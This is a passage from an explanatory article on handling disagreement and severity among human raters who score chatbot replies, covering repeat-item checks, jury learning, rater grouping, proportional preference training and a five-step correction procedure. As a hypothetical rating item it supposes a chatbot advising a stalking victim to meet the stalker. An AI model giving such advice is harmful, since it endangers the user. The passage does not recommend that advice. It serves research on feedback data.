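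Showing raters exactly the same item again, as in the consistency check described earlier, is a fairer test. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that repeats make up 5 to 8 per cent of each rater's work, with at least 15 to 20 per person. In the PRISM data, one participant scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Discarding ratings like these removes noise without penalizing anyone for treating different offences differently.

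### Keeping disagreement instead of averaging it away

A developer can also keep raters' disagreements and decide openly how to use them. In jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, a model predicts how individual raters would judge an item, and the developer chooses the mix of raters whose predicted votes count.

This makes the developer's choice visible, but the choice still affects the result. A ten-person jury with the same kinds of rater as in the 70/30 example would give the condemning reply 5.5 votes on average if three members were severe, and 4.5 if only one were. Changing two seats would therefore usually be enough to change which reply does better. Choosing jurors only by age or nationality would give little control over severity, if the weak link between demographics and judging style in Prolific's HUMAINE project also holds for moral judgements.

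Other researchers infer the groups from the ratings. *Modeling Multi-Rates Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* describes a method that sorts annotators into groups with similar perspectives and scores each text separately for how racist each group considers it. The ordinary Rasch model puts all raters on one scale and assumes that they differ mainly in severity. If one group thinks insults are worse than threats and another thinks the opposite, no adjustment for severity can reconcile them, so separate scores are more informative.

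Developers could also preserve disagreement in the chatbot's behaviour. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes training that reflects the share of people who hold each preference. If 30 per cent of people preferred the condemning reply, the chatbot would condemn the thief about 30 per cent of the time. That would prevent training from amplifying a small preference, but chance would determine whether a remorseful user received a condemning reply.

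Personalization avoids this lottery by giving each user the kind of answer they prefer, such as blunt criticism or a gentler reply. This works only if people's preferences are stable enough to learn. When Ghafouri and colleagues compared harm ratings for prompts that made the same request in different words, about 17 per cent of the pairs of scores differed by more than 30 points out of 100.

Personalization is also a poor solution when the answer affects someone else. A user who wants harsh advice about the flatmate who takes money from the shared jar may be happy to get it, but the flatmate bears the consequences and has no say in the chatbot's settings.

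### When severity is a legitimate view

Treating severity as an error can discount the judgment of people who have good reason to be severe. Suppose a user says a former partner has been following them, and a chatbot advises them to meet the partner and talk things over. Raters who have been stalked might score this reply very low because they recognize a danger that others miss. If they make up a tenth of the pool, they will lose a majority vote. A Rasch analysis might subtract part of their severity and flag the rest as erratic scoring.

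The same could happen to minorities and to cultures with stricter norms. Sachdeva and Boudol cite earlier evidence that people label hateful comments differently when the comments target their own group. A developer who corrects these raters towards the average treats the view of the people it happened to hire as the truth. Kirk and colleagues, who reviewed 95 papers on human feedback and related topics, criticize the common assumption that preferences are stable, universal and objective. If that assumption is wrong, a rater's distance from the average is weak evidence of a mistake.

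This is a strong objection to automatic correction, but leaving the scores alone can be unfair too. In the example with three raters, the condemning reply led on raw scores only because lenient Ana had read it and severe Ben had not. Users who would receive needless condemnation also have an interest in the result. Developers can correct severity fairly if they first find out what kind of severity it is:

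1. Before collecting ratings, state whose standard the model should follow and what will count as an error.
2. Estimate each rater's general severity from subjects that have nothing to do with wrongdoing, and correct only that amount. If a rater scores answers about recipes two points below colleagues and answers about stalking five points below, add two points to both and keep the remaining three-point difference on stalking.
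3. Use repeated items to find careless ratings, and apply the same test to harsh and lenient raters.
4. Ask people with unusual but stable views to explain them in private. If their reasons concern facts, such as the chance that a stalker will become violent, check the facts instead of counting votes.
5. Report results separately for groups with relevant experience or different norms, and include members of those groups when deciding which view the model should follow.

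In the last step, the developer may still overrule a rater. A shopkeeper who has suffered many thefts may sincerely want every shoplifter prosecuted, without knowing any fact that the other raters missed. If the developer decides that a chatbot for the general public should not follow that preference, it should keep the shopkeeper's original rating and record why it chose a different rule. If it relabels the data, as Movva and colleagues did with votes against refusals, it should keep both versions so that others can see whose judgements it changed.
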